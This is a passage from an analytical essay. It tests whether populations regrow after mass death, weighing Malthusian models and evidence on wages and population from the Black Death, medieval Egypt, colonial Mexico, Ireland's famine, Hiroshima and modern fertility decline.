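Workers gained partly at the expense of the rich. According to the figures that Jedwab and colleagues collect, the richest tenth of Europeans owned 65 to 70 per cent of all wealth in the early fourteenth century and about 50 per cent by 1450. This estimate covers little more than Florence and the lands of Savoy, so it may not represent Europe as a whole. For comparison, the two World Wars and the Great Depression together cut the richest tenth's share from about 90 to 60 per cent. In northern Italy the Gini coefficient of wealth, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything, fell from 0.715 before the plague to 0.669 just after it and 0.609 in 1450. Higher wages and lower rents allowed poorer people to buy property, and the many deaths split large estates among heirs.

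The historian Walter Scheidel argues that the plague reduced inequality only where markets in labour and land worked, because a lord who can stop his peasants from leaving does not have to pay them more. Serfdom weakened after the plague in western Europe but not in the east. In Spain inequality rose at first, because wages fell further than rents, and declined only from the late 1370s. Women gained less than men. English men and women on yearly contracts earned nearly the same before the plague, but by about 1450 men earned at least twice as much.

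Most of the gains were temporary. Inequality rose again in the sixteenth century as populations recovered, and the economic historian John Munro dates the end of the golden age to shortly after 1500. England and the Low Countries kept more of their wage gains than the rest of Europe, and Pamuk finds that a gap opened between them and other regions after 1450. In northern Italy the gains lasted until the sixteenth century and then steadily disappeared.

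The gains were also slow to reach many survivors of the plague. An English day labourer was probably better off within ten years. But a farm servant who was twenty in 1348 and worked on yearly contracts would have been in his forties before his pay bought noticeably more, and in his sixties before it bought a quarter more. Servants were best paid in the 1460s, and those servants were born long after the Black Death.

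## Testing the Malthusian explanation

English workers were much better off in the fifteenth century than before the plague, and by the seventeenth century England had regained its pre-plague population. The argument's third premise is that prosperity caused this recovery. The main alternative is that the population recovered because the plague gradually killed fewer people. Prosperity would promote recovery after almost any pure population shock, whereas a decline in plague deaths would explain recovery only from plague.

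In the Malthusian model, a fall in population raises income per person, and higher income then makes the population grow. Either effect could exist without the other. The evidence for the first is good, at least for England, but the evidence for the second is much thinner.

### The model step by step

In the simplest version, an economy's output depends on land and people:

Y = A × T^a × L^(1 − a)

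Here Y is output, T is the amount of land, L is the number of people, and A is productivity, which covers technology and anything else that lets the same people get more from the same land. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters. If landlords and workers trade in competitive markets, a is also the resource share, the fraction of output that landowners receive as rent. Dividing by L gives income per person:

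y = A × (T/L)^a

If land and productivity stay the same, income per person varies with population L as L^(−a). A disaster that kills 40 per cent of the population leaves 0.6 of it alive. With a = 0.5, the survivors' income per person rises by 29 per cent, because 0.6^(−0.5) = 1.29.

The feedback needs a second equation:

population growth per year = b × ln(y/y₀)

The steady-state income is y₀, and b is the strength of the feedback. When income equals y₀, the logarithm is zero and the population stays constant. When income is higher, the population grows.

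Let L₀ be the steady-state population, and measure the gap left by the disaster as ln(L₀/L). Income exceeds its steady state by a times that gap, and population grows at b times the excess, so each year the gap closes by a fraction a × b of whatever remains. It therefore has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

half-life = ln 2 / (a × b)

Suppose that doubling income adds half a percentage point to annual population growth. Then b is 0.005/ln 2, or about 0.0072, and with a = 0.5 the half-life is about 190 years. If doubling income adds a full point, the half-life is about 96 years. The table shows both cases after a 40 per cent loss of population.

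| Years after the disaster | Population, weaker feedback | Income, weaker feedback | Population, stronger feedback | Income, stronger feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | +29% | 60% | +29% |
| 50 | 65% | +24% | 70% | +19% |
| 100 | 70% | +19% | 78% | +13% |
| 250 | 81% | +11% | 92% | +4% |
| 500 | 92% | +4% | 99% | +1% |

With the weaker feedback, a population whose members are 29 per cent richer than their parents grows by less than 0.2 per cent a year at first. Growth then slows further, because each extra person slightly reduces the prosperity that drives it. Europe as a whole regained its old size after about 250 years, which is faster than either version of the model allows. Something besides the feedback, such as better productivity or new land, must have helped.

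### A plague that keeps coming back

The model does badly if the only shock is the one of 1348. Starting from England's 2.6 million people in 1351, it implies a population of between 3.1 and 3.6 million by 1450. Broadberry and colleagues put the actual figure at 1.9 million.

But plague returned for generations, and recurring deaths change the level at which population settles. Suppose that repeated epidemics kill an extra fraction m of the population in an average year:

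population growth per year = b × ln(y/y₀) − m

Population growth now stops when b × ln(y/y₀) equals m. Income settles at y₀ × e^(m/b), which is higher than before, and population settles at L₀ × e^(−m/(a × b)), which is lower. People must have more surviving children to make up for the extra deaths. In this model they do so only if they are richer, and they are richer only if there are fewer of them.

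An epidemic that kills 5 per cent of people every twenty years raises the average annual death rate by about 0.25 percentage points. With the weaker feedback, this halves the steady-state population and raises income by 41 per cent. With the stronger feedback, it lowers population by 29 per cent and raises income by 19 per cent. England's small and fairly prosperous population in the early fifteenth century may therefore have been close to its steady state under the disease conditions of the time. If so, a century without recovery doesn't refute the model.

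This defence makes the model hard to test, because it can fit almost any path if the plague deaths can be chosen freely. Independent evidence on those deaths would settle the matter, but nobody has a good series of them. Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, report that recorded plague outbreaks in Europe more than quadrupled between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, to a peak of 705 in the 1630s. If deaths had risen with outbreaks, the steady-state population would have been falling in the sixteenth century, when the populations of England and Italy were growing. But later outbreaks were mostly smaller and more local, and clerks kept better records, so the count is probably a poor guide to how many people died.

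### How much land mattered

The value of a determines how much richer the survivors become. The simple model also assumes that people can replace land in production to one particular degree. A more general formula drops this assumption. It comes from Weil and Wilde, in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, and gives the income per person that follows when population changes from L₀ to L₁:

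y₁/y₀ = ((1 − φ) + φ × (L₀/L₁)^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

φ is the resource share before the change. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour, tools and buildings can replace land and other natural resources. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the simple model with a = φ. For poor countries today, Weil and Wilde use a resource share of 30 per cent and an elasticity of 2, and find that a country with half as many people would be 26 per cent richer.

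Jedwab and colleagues used the formula to calculate how large the resource share must have been for the Black Death to raise income per person by 50 per cent. With a population loss of 40 per cent and an elasticity of 2, the share is about 75 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.6, which the economist Joshua Wilde estimated for England between 1200 and 1750, it is about 80 per cent.

Those are very high shares. World Bank estimates that Weil and Wilde cite put land's share of crop value at 37 per cent in South Asia and 57 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, and land's share should be lower in a whole economy than in farming alone. Economists who model long-run growth have mostly assumed a share of a third or a little more.

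The calculation looks less damaging when the gain and the loss are both measured in England. English income per head rose by roughly 50 per cent between the 1330s and the 1400s, and by then later plagues had cut the population to about half its earlier size. For a halving to raise income that much, the resource share needs to be only 54 to 64 per cent, depending on the elasticity, which is at the upper end of what's plausible for an economy in which most people farmed. Survivors also inherited barns, mills and animals, which had the same effect as extra land until they wore out. The Malthusian effect can therefore account for England's gain under plausible assumptions, but it can't account for Spain, where income per head fell. The formula always makes survivors richer because it leaves out the customers and trade routes that Spain lost.

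### Six centuries of English wages and population

The most thorough test of the feedback is *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025), which combines data on real wages and population in England for every decade from 1250 to the 1860s. The wages come from Gregory Clark's series for unskilled building workers. The population data are Clark's estimates of trends in villages and manors up to the 1520s, and a reconstruction by E. A. Wrigley and colleagues from 1540 onwards.

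Bouscasse and colleagues set out to explain the pattern in a chart of English wages against population. Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and wages rose a great deal. Between 1450 and 1600 the population grew and wages fell along nearly the same line, and by 1630 England was back almost exactly where it had been in 1300. If English farmers and craftsmen had become much more productive in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600. After that, the points move off the line because wages and population began to rise together.

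They measured the slope of the line by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because England's wage laws held down pay in that decade. The slope is 0.70, so a 1 per cent fall in population raised wages by roughly 0.7 per cent. Wages can respond more strongly than income per person, and with a plausible elasticity of substitution the slope implies a resource share of about 46 per cent, close to the 0.5 in the worked example.

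This is strong evidence for the Malthusian effect on income in England. The return to the starting point in 1630 is especially hard to explain by a permanent change to the economy, such as freer labour markets, unless an opposite change happened to cancel it.

They built a fuller model to estimate the feedback from the data. It includes tools and buildings, allows for occasional plagues and other population shocks, and makes population growth in each decade depend on income in the decade before. If people worked the same number of days every year, the feedback is tiny. Real wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, and on this estimate the rise added only 3 percentage points per *decade* to population growth. The half-life is 356 years.

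The feedback is stronger if the number of working days varies over time, as Humphries and Weisdorf estimate. A doubling of income then adds about 6 points per decade, slightly more than in the weaker version of the worked example, and the half-life is 115 years. The feedback is stronger because people worked fewer days after the plague, so their yearly income rose less than their wages, and the same rise in births was a response to a smaller gain in income.

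If the working year is assumed constant, the 95 per cent range for the feedback runs from slightly negative to four times the central value, so the data can't rule out zero feedback. If the working year is allowed to change, the range excludes zero. The case for a feedback in England therefore depends on the estimated length of the working year, which is one of the most disputed figures in the subject. The figures that Bouscasse and colleagues adopt probably understate how much people worked after the plague.

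They also assume a single strength of feedback from 1250 to the 1860s, though parents in 1800 may have responded to income quite differently from parents in 1400. When the number of working days is allowed to change, the model reproduces most of England's growth from 6 million people in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. That is impressive, but the strength of feedback was estimated partly from those years.

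### Half-lives from other studies

Other researchers mostly agree that the feedback was slow. For England after 1540, Anderson and Lee's *Malthus in state space* (2002) estimated a half-life of 107 years, while Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills estimated 431 years. Anderson and Lee explain that the feedback is hard to measure because births, deaths, population and wages all influence one another, while health and the demand for labour change without leaving a direct record. A rise in wages might result from a fall in population, cause the population to grow again, or both. According to *Modeling Malthusian Dynamics in Pre-industrial Societies*, most economic historians assumed that medieval economies were Malthusian until this work appeared, and many have disputed that assumption since.

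*Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (Deseau, 2023) adds up the separate responses of marriage, births and deaths to income. In this version of the model, the fraction of the gap that closes in each generation is the resource share times the sum of those responses. The middle published estimates for England are that a 10 per cent rise in income increases births and marriages by about 2.1 per cent and survival by 1 per cent. With a resource share of a half, about 15.5 per cent of the gap closes in each 25-year generation, which gives a half-life of 112 years. The lower and higher published estimates give half-lives of 230 and 64 years.

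| Place and period | Half-life in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| England, 1250 to 1760, constant working year | 356 | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| England, 1250 to 1760, changing working year | 115 | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| England, 1540 to 1870 | 107 | Anderson and Lee |
| England, 1540 to 1870 | 431 | Crafts and Mills |
| England, from published responses | 112 (64 to 230) | Deseau |
| Germany, 1730 to 1830 | 58 | Deseau |
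| Seventeen countries, 1470 to 1870 | 11 to 29 | Madsen and colleagues |

The last row, from a study by Jakob Madsen and colleagues, conflicts with nearly everything else. Deseau points out that they filled gaps in the historical record by interpolation. Such a fast recovery is also hard to reconcile with England's history. If half of any gap closed within 29 years, recurring epidemics would have had to kill about 2.2 per cent of the population in an average year to keep England's population at its 1450 level. That is roughly a tenth of the country every five years, in a period when outbreaks were becoming more local. With a half-life of 115 years, about 0.6 per cent a year would have been enough, which is still a lot but far easier to believe.

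Deseau also estimated the speed directly, by checking whether countries with unusually high income or population for their own history then grew more slowly. The most common half-life was about 120 years, but Spain's was less than 50. Spain was a frontier economy where income fell after the plague, yet it had one of the fastest estimated returns to normal. This is a reason to doubt that such estimates always reflect changes in births and deaths. For example, an error that overstates a country's income in one year will make its income seem to fall back quickly afterwards.

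A simulation of the Black Death in the same study appears to match English GDP per head after 1348. But Deseau first removed the long-run trend from the data with a filter that treats most movements lasting more than about twenty years as trend. This would remove most of a recovery with a half-life of a century, so the match is weak support for the Malthusian explanation.

### Why incomes might have stayed high

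Voigtländer and Voth keep the Malthusian framework but argue that, over some range, richer societies had higher death rates. After the plague, better-paid people spent more on cloth and other manufactured goods, which came mainly from towns. Early modern European towns were so unhealthy that deaths far outnumbered births, so Europe's death rate rose as more people lived in them. Higher incomes also gave princes more to tax and spend on war, and the great powers were at war in about nine years out of ten between 1500 and 1800. Marching armies spread the diseases that caused most war deaths, and growing trade spread disease as well.

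Such an economy can have two stable states, a poor one with low death rates and a richer one with high death rates. A small gain in wages disappears as the population grows, but a gain as large as the one after 1348 can push the economy past a threshold, so that it settles in the richer state. Voigtländer and Voth use this to explain why China, which the fourteenth-century plague also struck, did not follow Europe. They argue that Chinese cities were healthier and that a unified empire fought fewer wars.

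The account matters for the third premise because prosperity that raises death rates slows the return of population. But it can't be a complete explanation. With the same land and technology, higher income per person requires fewer people, and Europe had regained its old population by about 1600. If Europeans were still richer then, productivity must have risen. The English evidence doesn't fit the account neatly either, since a building worker's wage bought about as much in 1630 as in 1300, though GDP per head was still well above its level before the plague.

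Other historians explain peasants' earnings by the balance of power between lords and peasants rather than by the number of workers. If scarcity of labour alone determined what peasants earned, similar shocks should have had similar effects across Europe, but serfdom weakened in the west and survived in the east. This counts against the simple view that deaths automatically raise wages. It is weaker evidence about why population recovered, since serf families can grow just as free ones can.

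The institutional account also gives a reason to doubt the English estimates. If employers lost some power over workers between the 1340s and the 1360s, part of the rise in pay came from workers' greater freedom rather than the scarcity of labour, and the slope of 0.70 is too steep. Bouscasse and colleagues chose building workers partly because they were freer than peasants who owed labour to a lord, and they expect the bias to be small if coercion declined slowly.

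A study by Mattia Fochesato, which Jedwab and colleagues describe, combines the two views. It uses later plague outbreaks to identify population changes that wages did not cause. Between 1300 and 1800, wages and population were linked as the Malthusian model implies in southern and central Europe. In north-western cities, the link weakened after 1500. Fochesato suggests that labour institutions, fertility and technology may all have contributed.

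Historians also disagree about fertility. Women in north-western Europe typically first married between the ages of 24 and 26, and about 11 per cent of Englishwomen never married. Some historians, including Tine De Moor and Jan Luiten van Zanden, link this pattern to the labour shortage after the plague, which gave young women more chances to earn wages before marrying. On this view, the survivors' prosperity delayed births, which would weaken or even reverse the Malthusian feedback and help explain why England stayed rich and thinly populated for so long.

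Tracy Dennison and Sheilagh Ogilvie, whose survey of historical studies supplies the 11 per cent figure, dispute that late marriage explains why some regions grew richer. The evidence on women's pay does not support the theory either, because the pay of women on yearly contracts fell far behind men's in the century after the plague. People in a society where late marriage is the norm can also still marry earlier when times are good. Research that Deseau cites finds that higher real wages in England between 1540 and 1850 brought earlier marriages and shorter gaps between births. French couples between 1650 and 1820 also married younger when they were better off.

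### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Most of the evidence fits the Malthusian model, but it also fits other explanations. Wages rose when population fell and declined when it grew, but labour scarcity would produce that pattern even if income had no effect on births or deaths. Stable long-run wages don't settle the question either. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* shows in its analysis of Germany that wages can stay level without that effect, if a growing population brings enough new technology to make up for the shrinking amount of land per person.

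A better test is whether population growth slowed as people became poorer. If the Malthusian explanation is right, growth should have been fastest around 1450, when wages were high, and should have slowed as wages fell. If poverty did not slow growth, the population would have started to grow once the plague eased and continued at a rate that did not depend on wages.

England's population growth did not slow. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that the population grew by about 0.4 per cent a year between 1450 and 1541. If it had returned to its 1348 level by about 1630, it grew by about 0.6 per cent a year from 1541, while a day's pay was falling towards its level before the plague. This fits the model only if deaths from plague and other causes declined over the same period. Bouscasse and colleagues do find that persistent bad shocks held the population down until about 1500 and then stopped,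 but they infer those shocks from the population changes that income does not explain. Either way, much of the recovery came from falling mortality.

If the population estimates are right, something much stronger than the measured feedback drove England's quick rebound, before 1348, from the Great Famine. In the worked example, a loss of 12 per cent raises income by under 7 per cent and population growth by at most 0.1 per cent a year, about a seventh of the growth that followed the famine. Perhaps young couples who took over a dead tenant's holding could marry at once, whatever happened to average income. That mechanism would still be self-correcting, but it would depend on vacant farms.

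The cleanest evidence that income itself changes births and deaths comes from harvests, because the weather doesn't depend on population size. Nils-Petter Lagerlöf compared Swedish counties between 1816 and 1856 and found that a 10 per cent better harvest raised fertility by about 1 per cent and marriages by 1.6 per cent, and lowered deaths by 0.9 per cent. Deseau calculates that responses of this size imply a half-life of about 100 years. But Lagerlöf studied a farming population five centuries after the Black Death, and the gains lasted a season rather than a lifetime, so his estimates may not apply to the fourteenth century.

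The third premise is therefore only partly right. Plague survivors were richer and probably had somewhat more surviving children as a result, which would eventually have restored the population if the plague had not kept returning. But this effect was too weak to offset even moderate epidemics, and England's population recovered mainly once those epidemics became less deadly. After a disaster that went on killing at a low rate, survivors could be well fed and still not increase in number.

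## Other mass deaths, with and without recovery

Writers on catastrophe cite western Europe after 1348 partly because it recovered, which creates a selection problem. Suppose twenty societies each lose 40 per cent of their people, five regain their numbers, and one of those five later industrialises. The industrial society will have the best archives and the most economists curious about its past, so its history will become the standard example. A reader who knows only that example would think recovery was normal, although fifteen of the twenty societies did not recover.

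The argument's fourth premise is that societies generally recover from mass deaths as Europe did. Testing this properly would require a list of all such events and a count of the recoveries, which is hard to compile because the worst-hit societies often left the fewest records. We can't estimate the recovery rate from a handful of cases that turned out differently, but they can show whether recovery ever fails and what tends to go wrong.

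### Egypt, where the canals needed the dead

Plague reached Alexandria in 1347, the same year it reached Messina. The first epidemic killed between a quarter and a third of Egyptians, according to *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500* (Pamuk and Shatzmiller, 2014). The historian Michael Dols counted about 28 further outbreaks by 1517, and the historian 'Imad Abu Ghazi estimates that rural Egypt lost more than 40 per cent of its people over the whole period.

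Egypt's farms depended on the Nile flood. Each autumn, canals carried floodwater into huge basins enclosed by earth dikes, where it stood for forty to fifty days. Farmers then drained the basins and sowed the winter crop in the wet silt. Every flood clogged the canals, and farmers had to cut the dikes to let water in and out, so each spring labourers dredged the canals and rebuilt the dikes. *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch, 2014) cites fifteenth-century writers who put the workforce for the large regional works alone at 120,000 men. Nineteenth-century engineers recorded similar numbers of men working 100 to 150 days a year.

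An English village that lost half its people could turn its worst fields over to sheep, but an Egyptian district with the same losses still had to dredge the whole length of its canal with half the labourers. The work went undone, and by the early fifteenth century a flood of 19 or 20 cubits on the river gauge could leave fields dry, because silted canals kept water out of the basins and broken dikes let it escape too soon. A flood of 17 or 18 cubits had once watered most of the farmland, and anything higher had been dangerous. In 1432 the same flood inundated some districts and did not reach others. The basins lay in chains of up to eight, so one broken dike could ruin a whole chain, and each collapse left a smaller workforce with more to repair.

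Borsch estimates that farm output in 1517 was 42 per cent of its 1315 level. If the rural population had fallen by 40 per cent, each person produced about 30 per cent less than before the plague. Even if the population had halved, output per person would have been 16 per cent lower. The estimates are rough because they combine land surveys with other records that officials kept for different purposes, but only a large error would turn this loss into a gain.

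In the cities, however, real wages rose at first. On Pamuk and Shatzmiller's figures, an unskilled worker in Cairo could buy about 175 kilograms of wheat with a month's pay in 1323 and 223 kilograms in 1385. By 1430 this had fallen to 140 kilograms. Only about a dozen wage observations cover these two centuries, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The sequence is plausible, though, because labour became scarce at once, while the canals decayed over decades and food became more expensive as they did.

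Borsch blames the response of Egypt's military elite as well as the loss of labour. The elite lived in the cities and drew its income from rural estates. After the plague, it raised rents, replaced paid workers with forced labour and kept taxes meant for irrigation. English lords also tried to hold down wages, but with less success.

An earlier plague in Egypt gives a rough check on how much the irrigation system explains. The first plague pandemic began in 541 and recurred until the middle of the eighth century. Pamuk and Shatzmiller report estimates that the Byzantine Empire, which then included Egypt and Syria, had 26 million people in 540 and 17 million in 610, and that Egypt's population fell by a third or more. They call such figures only best guesses. Egypt's canals needed just as much labour then, yet a month's unskilled pay bought about 285 kilograms of wheat in 720, twice as much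 as in 1020. Wheat was unusually cheap in 720, but measured against a basket that also includes beans, meat, oil and cloth, pay was still more than a quarter higher than in 1020.

So Egyptian survivors of plague could be well off for a long time, which makes the conduct of the fifteenth-century elite look more important. The evidence is only suggestive, because the wage series begins almost two centuries after the first outbreak and there are no matching estimates of farm output.

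Prosperity did not bring a fast recovery in population. Egypt's population may not have started growing again until the tenth or eleventh century, so it took at least five centuries to regain its old size. Iraq's probably did so by the eighth or ninth, because its new Islamic rulers encouraged migration from Arabia. Pamuk and Shatzmiller also cite the historian Basim Musallam, who found that birth control was widespread in medieval Islamic society and that fertility stayed low after the Black Death.

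### The Americas, where the epidemics came with conquest

Nobody knows how many people lived in the Americas in 1492. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated about 8 million, and a later anthropologist, Henry Dobyns, estimated about 100 million. Many scholars think the Indigenous population then fell by 80 or 90 per cent over the next century and a half.

The uncertainty affects the date of recovery as well as the death toll. For central Mexico, the historians Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah worked from tribute lists and had to assume how many people each payment represented. They estimated that about 25 million people lived there just before the Spanish conquest and about 1 million in 1605, a loss of 96 per cent. Ángel Rosenblat put the pre-conquest population of all Mexico at only 4.5 million, which would make the loss closer to three quarters. Mexico had about 6 million inhabitants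 around 1800 and 25 million around 1950, so it recovered in less than 300 years on Rosenblat's estimate and in more than 400 on Cook and Borah's. By either date, many Mexicans had European or African ancestors, so the territory's population recovered more fully than the indigenous peoples did.

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, during the Spanish conquest, and other devastating epidemics followed in 1545 and 1576. Survivors had little time to replace the dead between epidemics. Meanwhile, the Spanish crown granted colonists the right to take tribute and labour from particular communities under the *encomienda* system, and officials moved scattered villagers into new towns.

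The effects of disease and conquest are difficult to separate, but the history of the Caribbean island of Hispaniola helps somewhat. The Spanish counted about 26,000 of its native Taíno people in 1514, and even the lowest common estimates for 1492 are around 100,000. Smallpox did not arrive until the end of 1518. Other diseases may have come earlier, but forced labour, hunger and violence must have caused much of the decline. By the middle of the century only a few hundred Taíno remained under Spanish rule, and colonists were bringing enslaved Africans to do the work. The Taíno never recovered as a separate society, although many Caribbean people today are descended from them.

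Free workers in Mexico eventually earned more as labour became scarce, much as workers did in England. Colonists also had other ways to get labour, and workers drafted for labour could not bargain for the higher wage.

### Ireland, where survivors kept leaving

Ireland's Great Famine killed a smaller share of the population than any of these epidemics, yet Ireland has still not regained its pre-famine population. Potato blight, a plant disease, arrived in 1845 and destroyed the crop that much of the rural population lived on. Lancaster University's *Troubled Geographies* gives a death toll of about 1.1 million by 1851, or roughly 13 per cent of the 8.2 million people counted in the 1841 census. Deaths and emigration together reduced the population by about 1.5 million in that decade, according to irishfamine.ie's *An Gorta Mór*.

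Ireland's population then kept falling long after the potato crop had recovered. Census counts reprinted in *Appendix B* from Robert Kennedy's doctoral thesis on Irish emigration show 5.8 million people in 1861, 4.5 million in 1901 and 4.2 million in 1926. Ireland lost more people in the 75 years after the famine than during it. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, the area that is now the Republic had over 6.5 million people in 1841 and about 4.8 million in 2016. The population of the whole island passed 7 million only recently.

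Ireland's population kept falling after the famine. On the Malthusian account it should have recovered, since the land and buildings remained and people who stayed earned considerably more over the following decades. But wages were even higher in Britain and the United States, and emigrants sent home money for their relatives' tickets. Births exceeded deaths for most of this period, but emigration more than cancelled the difference.

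Marriage also changed, as farmers increasingly left the whole farm to one child instead of dividing it. The heir waited to marry until the parents gave up control, and siblings without land emigrated or stayed single. By the early twentieth century about a quarter of Irish women in their late forties had never married. Population growth had slowed before the blight, from 14 per cent in the 1820s to 5 per cent in the 1830s, so the famine probably sped up changes that had already begun.

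Ireland is strong evidence that a population won't necessarily regrow after mass death, even if the survivors prosper. It is weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes everyone, because Ireland's population stayed small partly through emigration, which depends on there being a richer country to move to. But later marriage could keep a population small anywhere.

### Hiroshima, where the rest of the country survived

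The atomic bomb killed about the same share of Hiroshima's people as the plague killed of Europe's. Hiroshima for Peace's *PartⅠ Introduction* reports that around 140,000 people, roughly 40 per cent of the population, had died by the end of 1945, and that the bomb destroyed or burnt 92 per cent of the city's 76,327 buildings. A typhoon flooded the ruins in September. A survey that November found 137,197 people in the city, according to the City of Hiroshima.

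If the 140,000 dead were 40 per cent of the population, about 210,000 people survived, so over 70,000 of them must have been living elsewhere that November and could come back. Yamashita's *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* gives a population of around 400,000 by the spring of 1958, when the city held an exposition to celebrate its restoration. That growth of about 9 per cent a year is far more than births could have produced. The City of Hiroshima says that population and industrial production both returned to prewar levels at that time. Recovery therefore took nearly thirteen years, longer than the decade MacAskill gives in his comparison with the plague.

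Other bombed Japanese cities recovered in much the same way. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 cities during the war with their growth afterwards. They used deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of each city's wartime decline caused by bombing. In the simplest comparison, the typical city had returned to its old size *relative to other cities* by 1960. After allowing for each city's growth rate before the war, they found that the cities had made up about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Their second study, of 114 cities, found that the cities usually regained even the industries they had before.

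In the 144 Japanese cities that recorded deaths, the average toll was only 1 per cent of the population, so most of the missing people were refugees with homes to return to. Hiroshima is a harder test, and it took a little longer to recover. But Japan as a whole lost under 5 per cent of its people in the war, so a destroyed city could draw new residents from tens of millions of survivors.

Government grants explain little of the recovery. Davis and Weinstein calculate that reconstruction spending added less than one percentage point to the growth of the worst-hit cities between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by 55 to 96 per cent. Ordinary trade and migration between the cities and their undamaged hinterland helped more. In *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi found that the bomb destroyed Hiroshima's centre and spared its outskirts, and that the centre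 was again the densest part of the city within five years. They attribute this to residents and workplaces attracting one another.

### Conditions for recovery

| Case | Share killed | Time to regain old population | What else was lost | Did the cause persist? | Survivors' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, from 1347 | About 40% | About 250 years | Little | Yes, with weaker outbreaks over time | Rose in England and northern Italy, fell in Spain |
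| Egypt, from 1347 | 25–33% at first, perhaps over 40% by 1517 | Unknown, probably centuries | Irrigation works, gradually | Yes, until the nineteenth century | City wages rose, then fell; farm output per person fell |
| Middle East, from 541 | Perhaps 30% or more | About 250–350 years in Iraq, 500 or more in Egypt | Territory and armies, in wars | Yes, for two centuries | High wages in Egypt by 720 |
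| Mexico, from 1520 | About 75–96% | Under 300 to over 400 years | Native states, many villages | Yes, both epidemics and conquest | Free wages rose, but many people did forced labour |
| Ireland, from 1845 | About 13% | Not yet | Potato crops | No, but emigration did | Rose |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | About 40% | Nearly 13 years | 92% of buildings | No | Industrial output passed prewar level by 1958 |

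Regrowth over centuries is fairly common in these cases, but rapid regrowth is rare and higher incomes are far from certain. The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that other societies can expect what England experienced.

An end to the mass deaths comes closest to being necessary for recovery. Mexico and England grew once their worst epidemics had passed, while Egypt stayed depressed as plague returned. But it is clearly not sufficient, because Ireland did not recover even though its famine was over by 1852.

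Outside help made the largest difference to how fast places recovered. Migrants refilled Hiroshima, as they had many European cities after the plague, and migration also explains why Iraq recovered centuries before Egypt. Hiroshima is therefore no better a guide than those cities to a worldwide catastrophe, which would leave no unaffected region to send migrants.

Recovery depends both on whether buildings and machines survive a disaster and on whether enough people are left to maintain them. Hiroshima lost most of its buildings and recovered quickly, whereas Egypt declined for more than a century after the Black Death, even though the plague at first left its infrastructure almost intact. The dikes then crumbled because too few people remained to maintain them, and the survivors lost much of their capital too.

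Who benefited seems to have depended on who controlled land and labour, much as Scheidel argues for Europe. Egyptian peasants faced higher rents and forced labour, and many Indigenous Mexicans were forced to work. This pattern is suggestive but rests on a few cases, and it fits income better than population. Most Irish tenants had bought their farms by the 1920s, but Ireland's population went on falling or stagnating for decades. Conquest complicates the comparison too, because the people who took control of land in the Americas also brought the diseases and much of the violence.

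Only the losses in the Americas come near those in Parfit's second outcome, in which 1 per cent of humanity survives. If Cook and Borah are right, Mexico shows that a population can grow again after losing 96 per cent of its members. But immigrants joined the survivors in Mexico, who also had new livestock and trade with an intact Europe. The survivors also rebuilt under rulers they had not chosen.

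## Whether a modern population would grow back

Survivors of the Black Death who became richer probably raised slightly more children to adulthood. The argument's fifth premise is that people today would respond in the same way. This would require mass death to make the survivors richer, and richer people to raise more children to adulthood. The first condition is doubtful in a modern economy, and the second conflicts with two centuries of evidence.

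### The demographic transition

For most of history women had many children but lost many of them, so populations grew slowly. Over the past three centuries one society after another has moved to low birth rates and low death rates, which demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too.

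Fertility, the average number of children per woman, began to fall in France in the eighteenth century and in England in the nineteenth. Worldwide, it fell from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2 now (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*). Mothers bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 babies to have 100 daughters, and a few more to replace daughters who die young. The replacement rate is therefore about 2.1 where few children die, and slightly higher elsewhere.

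Two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is too low to keep the population steady, according to the economists Geruso and Spears in *With a Whimper*. Chamie (2026) reports in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* that the US rate has reached a record low of 1.6. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that humanity as a whole probably fell below replacement in 2026, which no war or pandemic had ever caused. Their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), covers 236 countries. In 219 of them, the country's own long-run trend is downward and not levelling off.

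So births have fallen while living standards have risen, which is the reverse of what the Malthusian feedback requires. The same pattern holds across countries, with women in Canada having about 1.5 children each and women in Nigeria about five.

This does not prove that a sudden gain in income would lower births. Schooling, contraception and women's paid work all changed along with income, and any of them could have done more to reduce family size. The link may even be turning positive again. In the conclusion of their paper in Sawyer (2026), *New Paper*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than poorer people in the same country, but they also expect even the highest national fertility rates to stay below replacement. A population regrows only if births exceed replacement, so a rise from 1.3 children per woman to 1.6 would only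 slow its decline.

### Three models of births after a disaster

Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than the death of 99 per cent of humanity assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would rebuild the population. The economists Alexandrie and Eden tested this assumption against standard population models in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), a working paper later published as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

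They consider both pure population shocks, such as a pandemic, and all-factor shocks, such as an asteroid strike that destroys land, buildings and machines in the same proportion as people.

The first model is the Malthusian one, in which the population feedback returns numbers to their old level after a pure population shock.

Other economists think that social norms determine family size, and that income matters little. If couples aim for two children because everyone around them has two, they will still aim for two after a pandemic. A society that lost half its people would then remain half as large as it would otherwise have been.

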